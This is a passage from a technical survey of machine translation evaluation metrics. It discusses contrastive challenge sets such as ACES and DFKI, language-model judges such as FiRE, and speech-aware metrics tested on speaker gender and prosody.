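The metrics detect omissions well but do much worse when a noun is too general, as when "car" becomes "vehicle". BLEURT is at chance on this error in ACES but got 92.7% of similar cases right in DEMETR. BLEU got 7% right in ACES and 69.5% in DEMETR. The gap is probably due to how the correct translation is worded. In DEMETR, both sentences are versions of the same machine translation, so apart from the error they are about equally close to the reference. In ACES, the wrong sentence is the reference with one noun replaced,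 so it can match the reference in almost every other word, even when the correct translation is worded differently.

The reverse happened with the *Ding* pairs, where a system failed because the correct sentence had an unusual wording. Both tests combine a single error with an unrelated difference in familiarity or similarity. ACES does this deliberately, because real systems also produce good translations that differ from the reference and bad ones that resemble it.

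For numbers and names, the dataset has three levels of this difficulty. At the easiest, the wrong sentence is an altered copy of the good translation. At the next, it is an altered copy of the reference, and the good translation is worded much like the reference. At the hardest, the good translation is worded very differently from the reference. Moghe and colleagues conclude that learned metrics that use a reference still depend on shared wording.

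Other examples test whether a metric uses the source. German distinguishes *Bäcker*, a male baker, from *Bäckerin*, a female one, while the English reference has only "baker". The metric has to score the correct translation higher, but only the German shows whether that is "female baker" or "male baker". BLEURT doesn't receive the source, so it can get this right only by chance. COMET does receive it, but Moghe's team found that most metrics with access to the source made little use of it.

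The newer metrics improve on BLEURT in the middle rows of the table, but not in all rows. In the wrong-language examples, the incorrect translation is in a language similar to the target, such as Catalan instead of Spanish. BLEURT rejected 77% of these and the xCOMET ensemble only 29%. Multilingual networks learn similar representations for sentences with the same meaning, whatever their language. This helps when comparing a translation to its source, but makes wrong-language translations hard to detect. CometKiwi has a related problem with untranslated text, because a sentence copied from the source matches it perfectly.

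No metric was best in every category. Moghe's team computed a single weighted score for each metric, which can range from −29.1 to 29.1. The highest scores in 2023 were 18.0 for KG-BERTScore and 17.9 for CometKiwi, neither of which uses a reference translation. The ranking partly reflects the test's design, because its examples often make the reference useless or misleading.

Some metrics give a score and also mark the words they treat as errors. To test these marks, Moghe's team added the location of the error to every ACES example. Four people independently marked 100 examples and agreed exactly on 82% of the marked passages. The best metric had an F1 score of 26.9 out of 100, which combines the share of errors it found with the share of its marks that were right. So even when a metric ranks a pair correctly, its marks may not reliably show why.

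### The DFKI challenge set

ACES covers many languages, but often with few examples for each. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) built a set that covers a single language pair in more depth. Moghe and colleagues report that its 2022 version had 19,347 German–English examples for more than 100 linguistic phenomena in 14 categories. The 2023 version added English–Russian and more English–German material.

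Many of the phenomena in LingEval97 do not appear in ACES, and Moghe's team recommend using both for metrics that will score German and English. ACES mainly tests whether a metric detects errors of meaning across languages, and its only fluency errors are in punctuation. A metric's results on ACES therefore give little information about how well it detects the agreement errors in LingEval97.

### Language models as judges

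In WMT's 2026 results, language-model judges agreed with people more closely than most conventional metrics did. Those results are for ordinary translations, so they do not show how well the judges detect a single wrong number or a missing negation.

The ACES results for such judges are poor but come from old models. GEMBA-MQM had a weighted score of 6.4 in 2023, about half of BLEURT's 12.0. Moghe and colleagues also asked three older or smaller models, including Llama 2 7B, to rate each translation. All three did worse than metrics based on shared words, and without a reference translation their correlations were negative in every category.

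A negative correlation here can result from tied scores, even if the model did not score the wrong translations higher. A tie counts as wrong, so a model that gave every translation the same score would get −1, the worst possible result. The software recorded a zero for any answer that contained no number, so two such answers would tie. Ties probably lowered GEMBA-MQM's scores too, because it gives the same score to translations with the same number and severity of errors.

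Asking the judge to compare the two translations directly would avoid many of these ties. Moghe's team tried this, but their models tended to name one option and then copy both translations, so it was unclear whether the models had compared them.

Newer models can do the task. In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed seven language models a source sentence and two translations, without a reference, and asked which translation was more faithful, which was more fluent and which better preserved the style. A final step combined the three answers. For comparison, three people judged each of 3,200 pairs of translations, with the option of calling a tie. Half the pairs were from English into Chinese and half from Russian into Chinese.

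FiRE's choices matched the human choices more often than those of metrics that score each translation separately, including xCOMET and CometKiwi. FiRE also beat two methods in which a language model lists errors. Those methods used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, while FiRE's main results come from DeepSeek-R1, so a stronger model may explain part of its lead. However, Gao and colleagues also ran the error-listing methods with other models.

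The separate criteria can reveal a weakness that an overall score misses. CometKiwi ranked the translation model ALMA-13B-R among the best of six systems, but FiRE ranked it second to last in faithfulness. A faithfulness score is still much broader than a minimal-pair test. It covers omissions, distortions and invented content together, and two systems' translations of a sentence usually differ in several ways.

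FiRE is good evidence that side-by-side comparison makes judges more reliable, but not that they detect each kind of error. Researchers could test this directly by giving a current model the ACES pairs side by side. They would have to show each pair in both orders, since a judge may favour whichever translation comes first, and report ties separately from wrong choices.

### Metrics that listen to the speaker

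The evidence for speech is more direct. In 2026, Züfle and colleagues tested metrics on contrastive pairs in which the right translation depends on how someone speaks or who is speaking. They used ContraProST for prosody and MuST-SHE for the speaker's gender. A woman and a man can say the same English sentence about themselves, but French, Spanish and Italian may require different word endings. Each of MuST-SHE's 1,612 pairs has one translation with the right gender and one with the wrong one.

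The table compares some of the metrics. The third column gives their agreement with human ratings of ordinary speech translations into German and Chinese, as Kendall's tau multiplied by 100. The last two columns give accuracy, counting ties as wrong.

| Metric | Input | Agreement with people | Speaker gender, French | Prosody, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | transcript | 34.6 | 60.6% | 50.0% |
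| BLASER | speech | 24.4 | 51.6% | 51.0% |
| SpeechQE | speech | 29.8 | 36.0% | 26.1% |
| SpeechCOMET, large | both | 34.4 | 58.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, fine-tuned | both | 49.9 | 6.3% | 17.8% |

Züfle's team built SpeechCOMET by adding a speech encoder to the COMET design. Qwen2.5-Omni, a general language model that accepts audio, serves here as a judge. After it was further trained on human ratings, its scores agreed with people's more closely than those of any other metric tested, but it had the lowest accuracy on speaker gender.

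Ties are again the cause. Züfle's team report that the text-only version of this judge gave both translations the same score in most pairs and was right on exactly half of the rest. The versions with audio followed the same pattern. If the fine-tuned judge was also right on half of the untied French pairs, it must have tied about 87% of all the French pairs. Its 6.3% therefore doesn't show that it preferred the wrong gender.

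CometKiwi's 60.6% also needs explaining, because the metric works from a transcript and cannot detect the speaker's voice. It also scored 61.5% in Spanish and 55.2% in Italian. Züfle's team describe text-only metrics as at chance on this test, but all three scores are above chance by their own significance test. Perhaps some transcripts reveal the speaker's gender. A preference for masculine forms would also raise the score if most speakers were men. Reporting accuracy separately for male and female speakers would help distinguish these explanations, as testing in both directions did for negation in ASL.

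BLASER was the only speech-based metric to score above chance on any kind of prosody, reaching 56% on questions and statements. Prompting Qwen2.5-Omni to pay attention to the speaker's gender or prosody did not consistently improve its results.

To check whether the metrics used the source, the researchers replaced each source with one from a different example. Agreement with people fell only from 20.1 to 17.0 for a version of SpeechCOMET that receives only speech, so its scores had depended little on what the speaker said. For Qwen2.5-Omni with speech alone and no further training, agreement fell from 32.0 to 3.9. Its scores clearly depended on the recording, but apparently only on the words. Probes could recover the speaker's gender from the model's internal representations, but this information did not affect the scores.
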